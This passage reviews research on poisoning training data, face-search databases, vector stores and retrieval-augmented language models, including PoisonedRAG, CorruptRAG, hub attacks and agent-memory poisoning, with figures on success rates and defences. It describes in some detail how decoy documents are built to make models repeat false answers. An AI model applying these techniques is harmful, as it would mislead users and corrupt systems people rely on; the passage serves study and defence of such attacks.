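Misinformation about a real subject falls in between. It needs no trigger, and it competes with true statements about the same subject but not with the rest of the database. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested this kind of poisoning on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. They sorted its sources by how easily an outsider could have added text to them. For example, they classed web pages as vulnerable and the medical papers in PubMed as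 stable.

Researchers used GPT-3.5 to write false but scholarly-looking articles on chosen medical topics, at less than $100 for 50,000 articles. They then trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters, and had people judge the models' answers. The false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training text. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models gave more harmful answers on both the targeted topics and other medical topics.

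The researchers then reduced the dose and trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on about 105 billion tokens. The smallest dose that still produced a significant increase in harmful answers was 0.001% of the tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles averaging 600 tokens each. These would have cost less than $4 to write. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained wrong information at this dose, but this is hard to interpret without the clean model's error rate. The experiment doesn't show whether 1,700 articles would be enough in a database ten times larger.

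Standard medical tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from the clean ones, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. NYU Langone's summary says that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the study's supplement describes only models that the team trained itself. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that good test scores can't serve as the main evidence that a medical model is safe. It adds that indirect prompt injection is often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data for systems that fetch documents or act as agents.

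Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They told the model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from PubMed, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful answers. The models had not learned to follow instructions, though, so the first two remedies might work better on a chatbot that has.

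The team proposes checking what the model writes against a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships that other researchers had extracted automatically from PubMed. A language model breaks each passage into simple statements, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache", and software flags the passage if any statement has no match in the graph.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These figures overstate how well the check works, because most of the passages in the test were harmful. Together with the reported overall accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that the check also flagged more than half of the harmless passages. At that rate, most alarms in a hospital would be false, because most answers there should be harmless. The check would also tend to reject true findings too new to be in the graph, and a decoy paper that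 got into PubMed could end up in the graph itself.

### Poison as protest

Artists can poison image generators with Nightshade, a free tool from researchers at the University of Chicago that alters pictures before they are posted online. The changes are almost invisible to people, but a generator that trains on enough of these pictures learns the wrong meaning for a word, and might draw a cat when asked for a dog. Its developers reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could do this for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a leading image generator at the time. Such a generator trains on an enormous number of pictures, but only a small part of them show any one subject, so a small number of decoys can change what it learns about that subject.

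The artists argue that companies took their work without asking and can ignore requests to stop. If scraped pictures might be poisoned, using them without permission becomes riskier and paying for a licence looks more attractive. On this view, Nightshade succeeds if it makes unlicensed training more expensive, even if it doesn't ruin a model.

In 2025 another group of researchers responded with LightShed, a tool that learns to recognise the pattern Nightshade adds to a picture, estimates it and subtracts it. LightShed detected nearly all the Nightshade pictures in its developers' tests. The developers presented it as a warning to artists not to rely on such protection. A company could run a tool like this over everything it scrapes, and an artist can't improve the protection on copies the company already has.

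Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, is more hostile. Its anonymous organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it, so they ask website owners to help feed corrupted material to the crawlers that collect training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement with similar aims. Its supporters hope that less reliable models will discourage companies from scraping creative work or building ever larger systems.

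If the interpretation above is right, this movement has chosen the harder goal of making a model worse in general, which means competing with all of its clean data. Even for the 13-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.1% of the training data would take about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, and leading models train on far more text. Companies also filter the data they collect. Poisoning one narrow subject would take far fewer documents, but it could mislead a patient asking about a drug.

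The main objection to these campaigns is that they could harm systems other than their targets. TechRadar argues that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are most at risk, as they often have narrower datasets and fewer checks than the big chatbots the protesters want to hit. It also points out that chatbots already repeat falsehoods, and that planting more adds to a problem the protesters complain about. The objection is weaker against Nightshade, because artists alter only their own pictures, although someone who asks a poisoned generator for a dog may still get a cat.

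TechRadar's account contains no example of a deployed model that got measurably worse because of a protest, and the figures for Nightshade come from its developers' own experiments. Outsiders would find an effect hard to detect because they would need to know which decoys the company had collected and kept. They would also need a matching model trained without those decoys, which only the company could build.

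## Decoys that crowd out the right match in similarity search

The volunteers who hide Anna from face search only need to add photos of other people that rank above hers. They don't need to change what a model learns, which is what Nightshade's users try to do.

Suppose the face-search company holds five unaltered photos of Anna, at distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 from a new photo a customer took of her. Three volunteers each add a decoy under their own name, at distances of 0.25, 0.28 and 0.33. Anna's photos are all still in the database, but the decoys have pushed them down the list. The top match is now wrong, although two of the top five results still show Anna.

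How much this helps her depends on k, the number of results the customer looks at. Evtimov and colleagues measure it in two main ways. Their "recall at k" is the share of the top k results that show the right person. Most search researchers call that precision and use "recall" for the share of all the right records in the database that appear in the top k, as Zhang and colleagues do. The discovery rate at k is the share of queries with at least one photo of the right person in the top k.

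| k | Photos of Anna in the top k | Recall at k, as Evtimov and colleagues define it | Recall at k, usual definition | Does the search discover her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | No |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 20% | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| 8 | 5 | 63% | 100% | Yes |

To keep all of Anna's photos out of the top five, the volunteers would need five decoys closer than 0.30, the distance of her nearest photo, but they have only two. The decoy at 0.33 lowers recall but can't stop a search from finding her.

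The names on the decoys matter as well. A service might reduce the top five to a single name by counting votes. Anna has two votes and each volunteer has one, so that service would still name Anna. If all three decoys carried Ben's name, it would name Ben. (For some voting rules, a keeper can prove how many decoys an answer will withstand.)

### How FoggySight places its decoys

Evtimov and colleagues designed FoggySight for people who can't control the photos a company has already scraped or the ones strangers take of them. The volunteers, whom the paper calls protectors, can alter only the photos they post from now on. In the main version of the attack model, the protectors also know the company's face-recognition model, perhaps because it leaked or the company uses a public one.

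The researchers first tested what a person can do alone by altering her own photos so that their embeddings move away from where they belong. This worked well when she could alter all of her photos in the database. When she could alter only three-quarters of them, the discovery rate rose sharply. A few clean photos were enough to identify her, so she also needed decoys from other people.

To make one, a protector takes a photo x of himself and picks a target v, a point near the embeddings of Anna's photos. Software then looks for the change δ that minimises

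D(f(x + δ), v), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

Here f is the company's model, and D is the squared distance between two embeddings scaled to length 1. The calculation is the same as for an adversarial perturbation. The limit ε is relative to the standard deviation of the pixel values, so an ε of 0.04 can't be compared directly with limits such as 8/255.

The search for δ rarely succeeds completely, so the decoy usually lands near v instead of on it. Nobody knows exactly where the query will land either, so the choice of v matters. Evtimov and colleagues compared four choices of v using 50 photos of each of 19 people from a standard collection of faces. They altered every photo 18 times, once towards each of the other people, which gave 17,100 decoys. They then built reference databases from clean photos and decoys, and searched them with other photos of the same people.

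- **One photo of Anna, the same for everybody.** This is the easiest to coordinate and reveals the least about her. It was also the weakest, and the top match was still right 80–90% of the time.
- **A photo of Anna that each protector picks at random.** With ε at 0.04 or more, the top match was right only about 20% of the time.
- **The mean of Anna's embeddings.** The right person made up more of the results than with random photos, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points. However, searches that returned 100 photos discovered her less often.
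- **A random point from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and spread as Anna's embeddings.** This did as well as the mean or slightly worse.

The paper is inconsistent about which choice is best. Its introduction recommends the mean, while the comparison above favours random photos. However, the mean reduced recall with the fewest decoys when ε was 0.06 and the search returned 50 photos, and the later tests used it.

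When protectors aimed at random photos and the search returned 100 results, the results always included at least one photo of the protected person. The researchers argue that this matters little if the results also include many other people. Nearly everyone in the database appeared in those results, but the database held only 19 people, so the test can't show how well someone would be hidden among millions.

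### How many decoys it takes

For protectors who know the company's model, the paper gives a figure of 2–4 decoys per clean photo at ε = 0.04. Elsewhere it says at least 5 per clean photo are needed to make the top match wrong more than half the time, but doesn't state an ε. The two figures may describe different levels of protection, so the safest reading is that a few decoys per photo make a noticeable difference when the model is known.

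Protectors who don't know the company's model can design decoys on models they have and hope the decoys also work on the company's. To improve the odds, Evtimov and colleagues made decoys that still worked after random cropping, brightness changes and noise. When these decoys were made on one network and tested on another with the same design but different training data, enough of them cut the share of correct top matches from about 90% to below 40%.

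They also tried Microsoft's Azure face service, whose model they couldn't inspect, using decoys designed against both networks at once. Azure identified the right person less than 10% of the time with 36 decoys per clean photo and ε = 0.5. At that rate, someone with 20 photos in the database would need 720 decoys, compared with 40 to 80 for a known model. The researchers counted a reply of "no match" as a success for privacy, so the figure doesn't show how often Azure named someone else. They thought the altered photos still looked acceptable, but didn't ask users.

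Protectors take a risk, because a search for Anna may lead to them. If Ben supplied every decoy, a stalker or a police officer looking for Anna would be sent to Ben, and might do to him what they intended for her. Evtimov and colleagues therefore want no protector to supply too large a share of any one person's decoys. If each protector gave at most 10 decoys, hiding someone with 20 scraped photos from Azure would take 72 protectors. The researchers suggest that a social media company could organise this, or users could do so through a browser extension. The extension would not need the consent of the person it protects, since protectors could collect her public photos themselves.

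### Photos that can't be changed and models that can

Fawkes, a free tool released in 2020, lets users act alone by altering their own photos. Face-recognition software then learns to link the user's name with features the user's real face doesn't have. A later, unaltered photo of the user should not match the altered ones, which the tool's developers call cloaks. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads by April 2021, and a similar tool called LowKey appeared in January 2021.

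Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that tools like these can't give lasting protection. A user has to alter a photo before posting it and can't change the copy the company scrapes. The company chooses its model afterwards and can replace it at any time. A cloak therefore has to fool every model anyone develops for as long as the user's face stays recognisable.

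The researchers tested cloaking on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked all of one celebrity's photos in the reference database, and the software gave each new photo the name of its nearest neighbour. They averaged the results over 20 celebrities. With an older face model, the software misidentified 55–77% of the new photos of cloaked celebrities, compared with 8% for unprotected ones.

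The researchers then improved the search in several ways. They ran the public cloaking tools on other people's photos and trained the model to give a person's cloaked and uncloaked photos similar embeddings, after which cloaked users were no harder to identify than anyone else. They also trained a detector that caught 99.8% of cloaked photos, and only 0.2% of the photos it flagged were false alarms. Detection was less reliable against tools missing from the training data. For example, a detector trained on LowKey caught only 44% of photos cloaked by Fawkes.

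The company could also wait for a model that the cloaks don't fool. The April 2021 version of Fawkes always fooled the model it was designed against, but it failed against MagFace, a model published that March. LowKey fooled MagFace but largely failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces. Updating the tool didn't protect earlier users. The second version of Fawkes could fool one model when used alone, but that model made errors only 6% of the time when half of a person's photos had cloaks from the first version and half from the second.

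Evtimov and colleagues had expected companies to avoid models that resist altered photos, because such models tend to be less accurate on ordinary photos. But Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a system that ran the most accurate model first and used the resistant one only when the first found no close match. This system kept the accuracy of the first model and most of the resistance of the second.

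### How far the objection reaches crowding out

These experiments tested only cloaks, and part of the case against cloaks doesn't apply to FoggySight. A single uncloaked photo in the database was enough to undo most of a cloak's protection, whereas FoggySight's decoys are meant to outrank the clean photos a company already has.

The argument about newer models should apply, however. A decoy works only while the company's model places Ben's altered photo near Anna's photos. If a new model places it back among Ben's other photos, Anna's clean photos become the nearest matches again. Decoys may stop working sooner than cloaks, because a cloaked photo can end up almost anywhere far from the user's real face, but a decoy has to end up close to one particular person. Decoys against Azure had to be numerous and heavily altered, which suggests how hard it is to get that close on an unfamiliar model.

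Unlike people who rely on cloaks, protectors can post fresh decoys designed for the new model. The company's best defense is to search only photos posted before the first face-poisoning tools came out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues propose this specifically against collaborative schemes. It excludes every later decoy, whatever model it was designed for, but it also excludes anyone who had no photos online by then, and it works less well as faces age. The researchers didn't test it, though they cite earlier work in which software matched photos of people taken ten years apart.

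A decoy also gives the company less warning than a cloak. A cloaked user's new photo usually has no close match, which prompts the system to try its second model, but a decoy provides a close match to the wrong person. The researchers suggest running the detector on whichever photo comes first and switching models if it looks altered, but they did not test this either.

No improvement in the model would stop one kind of decoy. If Ben posts an unaltered photo of Anna under his own name, a better model will match it to Anna more reliably. To catch this decoy, the company would have to notice that the photo doesn't resemble Ben's others.

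On this evidence, crowding out the right match can create doubt about who is in a photo, at least for a while, but it is not reliable enough to depend on for safety. Evtimov and colleagues also warn that FoggySight is not sufficient for people who must avoid being found.

### Why one record can lie near everything

FoggySight needs separate decoys for each person it hides. A hub, by contrast, is a single record that appears in the results of many searches because it lies near many unrelated queries. Some hubs arise by accident, but attackers can also build them.

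These decoys are possible because distances vary little relative to their average when embeddings have hundreds of coordinates. Suppose the records scatter around a central point in d independent directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The squared distance from a record to the centre averages d, while the squared distance between two records averages 2d because both of them vary. With d = 500, these averages are 500 and 1,000, and the squared distance between two records typically differs from its average by only about 63. A decoy at the centre is therefore closer to almost every record than any other record is. With d = 2, the distances vary so much that many records are closer to another record than to the centre.

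Almost all honest records also lie well away from the centre. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, proved a version of this result for data that varies more in some directions than in others. The result requires, roughly, that the number of directions that matter be large compared with the logarithm of the number of records, so the centre's advantage shrinks slowly as a database grows.

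Real collections contain many topics, and a point in the middle of all of them may not be close to any. When Li and colleagues placed decoys at the overall centre, the decoys took about 30% of the top-ten places. They then divided the records into more than 3,000 clusters and placed decoys at the centre of each. These decoys took between 29% and 81% of the top-ten places, depending on the collection and the search model.

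Those decoys made up about 1% of the database, or 10,000 in a collection of a million records, which is a lot to add unnoticed. The attacker also has to insert embeddings directly rather than derive them from the text stored beside them. That could happen if a keeper downloads a public dataset with ready-made embeddings. In tests on three such datasets, more than 93% of queries returned at least one decoy in the top ten. A keeper who computes every embedding from the stored text would overwrite the false ones.

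### Hubs made of text

An attacker who can submit only text has to find words whose embedding lies in the right place. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this with a search model they had full access to. They grouped a large set of sample questions by similarity and made one decoy passage per group. Starting from an ordinary passage, their software replaced one word or word fragment at a time, keeping changes that raised the passage's average similarity to the questions in its group. They added the decoys to 2.68 million Wikipedia passages and tested them on new questions. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one decoy reached the top 20 results.

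| Search model | 1 decoy | 10 decoys | 50 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on search questions | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on similar questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 decoys, under 0.02% of the collection, the figure reached at least 50% for every model. The decoys also worked in collections they weren't designed for. Fifty of the Wikipedia decoys reached the top 20 for 94% of questions about finance. But the decoys hardly worked on other search models, and never on BM25, a standard method that matches keywords instead of embeddings. The attacker also needs realistic questions. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, a 2025 study that repeated the method, notes that the original assumes access to a complete training set of questions.

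Much of Contriever's weakness came from scoring a passage by the inner product of two embeddings, which grows with the length of the passage's embedding as well as with how closely the two point in the same direction. The decoys had unusually long embeddings. When Zhong and colleagues capped embedding length, attack success fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary questions with a right passage in the top 20 fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The decoys were also mostly gibberish, and a small language model could distinguish them from real passages almost perfectly. Both defences might fail against an attacker who planned for them. In a test where each decoy had to begin with a fixed sentence of misinformation, ten decoys still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions.

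A decoy can reach the top 20 without crowding out the right answer. When Zhang and colleagues added a single hub to an image gallery, the share of captions for which the right image came first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. But the right image was still in the top ten for 79.8% of captions, compared with 81.0% before, because a single record can take only one place.

### Hubs between pictures and text

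Zhang and colleagues say their hub image did so well against captions because the search model places images and texts in the same space, but in fairly separate regions. On a scale where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way, captions and their correct images had an average similarity of 0.311. The hub averaged 0.392 with all the captions, so it matched a typical caption better than the correct image did. Image queries already lie close to other images, so the hub seldom came first for them, though it reached the top ten for 87.7%.

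The researchers also made hubs that targeted particular subjects. They sorted the captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and designed each hub for one group. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their own group and for 8.6% of captions overall. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word were weaker, ranking first for 28.6% of their target captions, but they were harder to notice because they almost never appeared for other captions.

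Query-bank normalisation, a common remedy for accidental hubs, works against general hubs but not against hubs aimed at one group. It keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any record that is unusually similar to many of them. This cut the share of captions for which the general hub came first from 85.1% to zero. Hubs aimed at one group still came first for 95.3% of their targets, because few queries in the bank resembled those targets. The database's keeper also has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a record, or a new hub will work until the next update.

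### Testing a database for crowding and hubs

To test for crowding, the keeper picks people or subjects with several records of known origin, including some with only two or three, since these take the fewest decoys to hide. The keeper holds back one record of each as the query and searches both the current database and a trusted snapshot. For each search, the keeper notes the rank of the nearest right record, recall and discovery at k (the number of results users see), and how many different names appear. If Anna's nearest photo has dropped from first place to fourth since the snapshot, the keeper should examine the three records now above it.

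A decoy made from Ben's photo should lie close to Anna's photos and far from Ben's others. Embedding it with a second, differently trained model may place it near Ben's other photos again. If it stays near Anna's, the photo may actually show her or someone who looks like her, and a person should check. FoggySight spreads decoys among many protectors, which creates another clue, because a tight cluster of faces under dozens of different names is unlikely to occur without tampering. The keeper should also add test decoys to a copy of the database, varying the number per clean photo, to learn how many it takes to make the top match wrong.

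Hubs require a different test, because they can appear anywhere. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool for this. The tool runs thousands of searches, using stored records, cluster centres and, where available, real queries. It counts how often each record appears in the top 20, giving more weight to high ranks. It then measures how far each count is above the median, in units of the median deviation, because a few extreme hubs would distort an ordinary average and standard deviation. It also checks whether a record appears for unrelated topics and whether it keeps appearing when the queries change slightly.

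Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in a gallery of about 5,000 images. The detector scored nine of them among the ten most suspicious records and all ten among the top 20. The attack software was not designed with the detector in mind, so an attacker who knew about the detector might do better. Hubs for a single subject were harder to find. When 15 general hubs were also present, a scan of the whole gallery put none of the ten subject-specific hubs among the ten most suspicious records, but a scan using only queries about the subject found them all. The database's keeper should therefore repeat the scan for each subject where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

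A larger database needs more queries. The average count per record is the number of queries times k, divided by the number of records. With 10,000 queries and a k of 20, the average is 40 for a gallery of 5,000 images but only 0.2 for a million passages. At least 800,000 of those passages would never appear, so the median and the median deviation would both be zero, and the basic score could not be calculated. The keeper would need many more queries, or could inspect the records with the highest counts instead.

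Habler and colleagues also scanned a million ordinary web passages, and all of them scored below 10, while their planted hubs had scored 13–17. However, they had planted those hubs in the much smaller galleries, so a keeper would need to plant hubs in a copy of the real database before adopting 10 as a cut-off. Even a well-calibrated scan would probably miss the three decoys around Anna, which appear only when somebody searches for her.

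## Decoys in document stores that language models consult

A decoy document in a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system must meet two conditions, which *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search must fetch the decoy for the target question, and the language model must then give the decoy's answer instead of the one in the genuine documents retrieved with it. A gibberish hub can come first in thousands of searches, but it fails the generation condition because it contains no false claim for the model to repeat.

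Together they determine the attack success rate:

success = share of questions for which the search fetches the decoy × share of those for which the model gives the decoy's answer.

In tests by Korn, the search returned a plainly written false passage among its ten results for about 61.5% of questions. When it did, a basic RAG system gave the false answer 52.1% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 32%, close to the 32.8% measured over all questions. The search returned a decoy designed as an attack for nearly all questions, and the system gave the decoy's answer to 83.0% of them.

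Zou and colleagues also tried documents that met only one condition. Documents containing only the target question always reached the model, but produced the wrong answer for only 3% of questions. Text optimised to make the model give the wrong answer succeeded 2% of the time, because the search didn't fetch it. False passages with nothing added to help the search find them succeeded for 69% of questions with one database and for all questions with another, where the search fetched nearly every such passage.

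Researchers have studied these attacks much more than ways to protect the stores. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly describe attacks, 42 involve poisoning the store before any search takes place. Only 4 of the 56 studies of defences focus mainly on protecting the store itself.

### Five decoys per question

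PoisonedRAG builds each decoy from two parts, one for each condition. The attacker asks a language model for a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer, then gives a model only that passage and asks it the target question. If the model doesn't give the wrong answer, the attacker asks for another passage. Getting a passage that worked took fewer than three attempts on average.

The second part goes in front of the passage and is meant to make the search retrieve the decoy. An attacker who doesn't know the search model uses the target question itself, since no other text is more similar to it. If the attacker knows the model, they can swap words to bring the decoy's embedding even closer to the question's, as with hub passages.

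In the main tests, the attacker couldn't see the database or use the language model. The researchers took 100 questions from each of three public collections, whose databases held 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They added five decoys for each question, and the system fetched five passages per question. Across eight language models, the attack succeeded for 88–97% of questions in the Natural Questions collection, 93–99% in HotpotQA and 89–96% in MS-MARCO.

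Knowing the search model didn't always help the attacker. On Natural Questions it raised the share of decoys among fetched passages from 96% to 100%, but on MS-MARCO the attack success rate against one language model fell from 91% to 74%. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damaged the decoys' meaning.

The success rates overstate how often decoys turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Without decoys, the default system answered only 70–83% of the questions correctly, depending on the collection, so some successes replaced an answer that would have been wrong anyway. The researchers also counted a success whenever the wrong answer's text appeared in the response, even if the response went on to reject it. When they read the responses themselves, the rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

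The larger problem, as noted earlier, is that five decoys can fill all five places, so the experiment hardly tests the second condition.

### One decoy among honest documents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked how much genuine evidence a search usually finds. For most of 50 questions from Natural Questions, fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant to the answer. Five decoys would therefore nearly always outnumber the genuine evidence. The researchers limited the attacker to one decoy per question, which takes fewer resources and is harder to notice.

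PoisonedRAG became much weaker under this limit. The researchers' own attack, CorruptRAG, did not, because its decoy also gives the model a reason to discount the honest passages. The decoy says that many documents give the correct answer but are outdated, and that the latest data support the wrong one. The researchers say this exploits language models' tendency to trust recent information. One version of the attack uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, which is meant to mislead the system on related questions too. The table gives the success rates on Natural Questions.

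| One decoy per question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, search model unknown | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| A direct instruction to give the wrong answer | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, prose | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

Over all three collections, CorruptRAG succeeded for 84–98% of questions. Fetching 30 passages instead of five made little difference. Giving the model additional correct passages helped more, but mainly against the simpler attack, PoisonedRAG, whose success rate fell from 69% to 14%. CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. Extra correct passages therefore protect much better against decoys that merely contradict them than against decoys that give a reason to disregard them.

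Decoys that contain a direct instruction are easier to recognise. A detector based on a language model caught 95% of them, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's decoys, which read like statements of fact.

CorruptRAG's attacker has to know the question and its correct answer, which is usually easy to get by asking the system. The tests used each question's exact wording. When software reworded the questions before the search, the template version still succeeded 91% of the time on Natural Questions. Success on MS-MARCO fell further, to between 74% and 79%.

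### The same decoy in four systems

All these results come from the simplest kind of RAG system, which searches once and answers once. Korn tested the prose version of CorruptRAG on that kind and three others, using 921 questions from Natural Questions. All four used GPT-5-mini as the language model.

- **Plain:** the model reads ten passages and answers.
- **Agent:** the model decides what to search for, and can search again or open a particular document before answering.
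- **Debate:** ten copies of the model each read one passage, propose an answer and argue over several rounds. Another copy then writes the final answer.
- **Recursive:** the model receives every passage from every Wikipedia article that the search touched, typically about 2,600 passages. It writes code to sort and compare them, and calls itself to read parts of the collection.

Each system answered every question three times: with no decoy, with CorruptRAG's decoy, and with a naive false document as a control. The control was a passage of 80–120 words in the style of the reference documents. It stated the same wrong answer as the decoy, but nothing in it was designed to make the search retrieve it or to discredit other sources. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the system answered correctly without a decoy and for which it received the planted document.

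| System | Correct with no decoy | Success of the naive false document | Success of CorruptRAG's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The naive document's results should worry even a keeper who doesn't expect an attack. The plain system gave the false answer about half the time with this document, and an outdated guideline or a mistaken entry looks much like it.

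CorruptRAG's decoy has two advantages over the control. It includes the question, so the search fetches it more often, and it calls the competing sources outdated. To separate these effects, Korn looked at the questions for which the search had fetched both the decoy and the control. On these questions, any difference in success must come from the text. The rest of the overall difference can be attributed to the search.

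For the plain system, the decoy's success rate was 50.2 percentage points higher than the control's. The framing accounted for 32.2 of those points and the search for 18.0. Framing accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points for the agent and 8.2 of 8.4 for the recursive system. The debate was the only system in which framing made no measurable difference. This comparison divides up an observed gap, so it doesn't prove that removing the framing would prevent the same number of errors.

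The agent's ability to search again helped a lot against the control, perhaps because it could find other documents that agreed with one another, but it helped less against the decoy. The agent's wrong answers would often give users a persuasive reason to ignore the right one, since 63% of them repeated some of the decoy's language about outdated or incorrect sources, compared with 34% for the plain system.

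The recursive system did best, probably not only because of the dilution mentioned earlier. The naive document was available to it for about 94.5% of questions, compared with 61.5% for the plain system, but misled the recursive system less often. A fair comparison would give both systems the same passages, but about 90% of the larger collections were too long for the model to read at once. The recursive system was also slow, taking a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 11.0 for the agent and 6.4 for the plain system.

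### Why the debate so often gave no answer

Even with no decoy in the store, the debate offered several answers without choosing between them for 29.6% of questions and gave no answer for 11.7%. Korn attributes this to the last step, in which the copy that writes the final answer could not reliably settle disagreements. The way the system divides the evidence may add to the problem, because if only a few of the ten passages are relevant to the question, most copies argue from passages that don't contain the answer.

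With the decoy added, the debate was even less decisive and gave several answers to 52.2% of questions and none to 19.4%. Only 14 of its 921 responses settled on a wrong answer, compared with 668 for the plain system. Most of the debate's "successful attacks" must therefore be responses that mentioned the false answer without choosing it. These are less dangerous than confident errors, but a system that can't answer two questions in five is of little use.

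The original designers of the debate method reported better results, but Korn's version uses a different language model and shows the copies different information between rounds. The test is therefore better evidence about this version than about debate in general. The whole experiment also used one language model and one set of short factual questions, many of which the model could probably answer from its training. Korn cites other tests in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude models resisted decoys markedly better than others, so the figures might differ with another model.

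Very few responses from any system warned the user of a conflict. A language model used as a judge rated the plain system as giving the right answer and pointing out the conflict in 7.5% of cases. Human checks suggested that about half of those cases were misjudged, which would put the true figure at 3–4%.

### Decoys that don't resemble one another

Planting several decoys for one question makes them easier to detect, because they tend to resemble one another and some defences look for groups of similar passages. In *Divide and Doubt* (September 2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues designed a set of five decoys to avoid this. Four support the wrong answer in different styles, with different reasons and little shared wording. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, without stating that answer, and then reports a later check that favours the wrong one.

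The researchers compared these sets with PoisonedRAG's on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They used three open-weight language models and nine set-ups, one undefended and eight with published defences. When the attacker didn't know the search model, average success on HotpotQA was 67.4% with these sets and 53.4% with PoisonedRAG's. On Natural Questions the averages were 60.6% and 54.1%, though PoisonedRAG did better in 9 of the 27 combinations of model and set-up.

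Variety among the decoys helped mostly against defences. Without a defence, it made almost no difference, with both attacks succeeding about 90% of the time on HotpotQA. Against one filter that removes clusters of similar passages, variety raised average success from 2.3% to 29.0%. When Chen and colleagues dropped their limits on shared wording in a separate test, the share of fetched decoys that survived this kind of filtering fell from 90.5% to 42.9%.

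Using one decoy to cast doubt rather than add support also raised average success by 6–7 points, whether the attacker had two decoys or five. This fits the results for CorruptRAG, where undermining the honest documents also worked better than contradicting them.

A keeper who tests a filter with five near-copies of the same false statement will therefore overestimate how well it works. Checking documents one at a time can also miss decoys. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false answer between documents that each look harmless, so the model reaches the false conclusion only when it reads them together.

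### Stores linked as graphs

Some systems give the model material derived from the documents instead of the original passages. In a graph-based store, a language model first extracts people, places, events and the relations between them from every document. The software links these into a network and groups closely connected items. The system then answers from part of the network or from summaries of the groups.

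This hinders decoys written for an ordinary store. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KEPo*, found that PoisonedRAG succeeded for 79.8% of questions on average in a plain RAG system. In a leading graph-based system, it succeeded for 40.1% when the system searched for individual items and 10.7% when it used the group summaries. The question at the front of a PoisonedRAG decoy contains no complete relation for the software to extract, and the false claim is poorly connected to everything else in the graph.

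The protection depends on the attacker not expecting a graph. The KEPo attack invents a history in which the true situation gradually develops into the false one. This ties the false claim to facts already in the graph and again presents the correct answer as something that used to be true. These decoys succeeded for 72.2% of questions when the system searched for individual items and 31.7% when it used the summaries.

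### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent that works for someone over weeks can't keep every conversation in its context window, so many agents save notes and search them before starting a new task. The notes are a reference database that the agent writes for itself. If the agent reads a decoy in an email and records it as one of the user's preferences, the decoy can affect later tasks even after the email is gone.

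For decoys in an agent's memory, the usual two conditions apply, but the agent must also save the decoy first. Most agents seem to do so readily. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that agents stored planted notes 98% of the time on average and acted on them about 60% of the time. Storage was near-perfect except in two systems that rewrite material before saving it, which sometimes lost the decoy. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which examined the search step, one kind of memory system fetched poisoned notes for 90–95% of later questions on a related subject and 3–8% of questions on unrelated ones.

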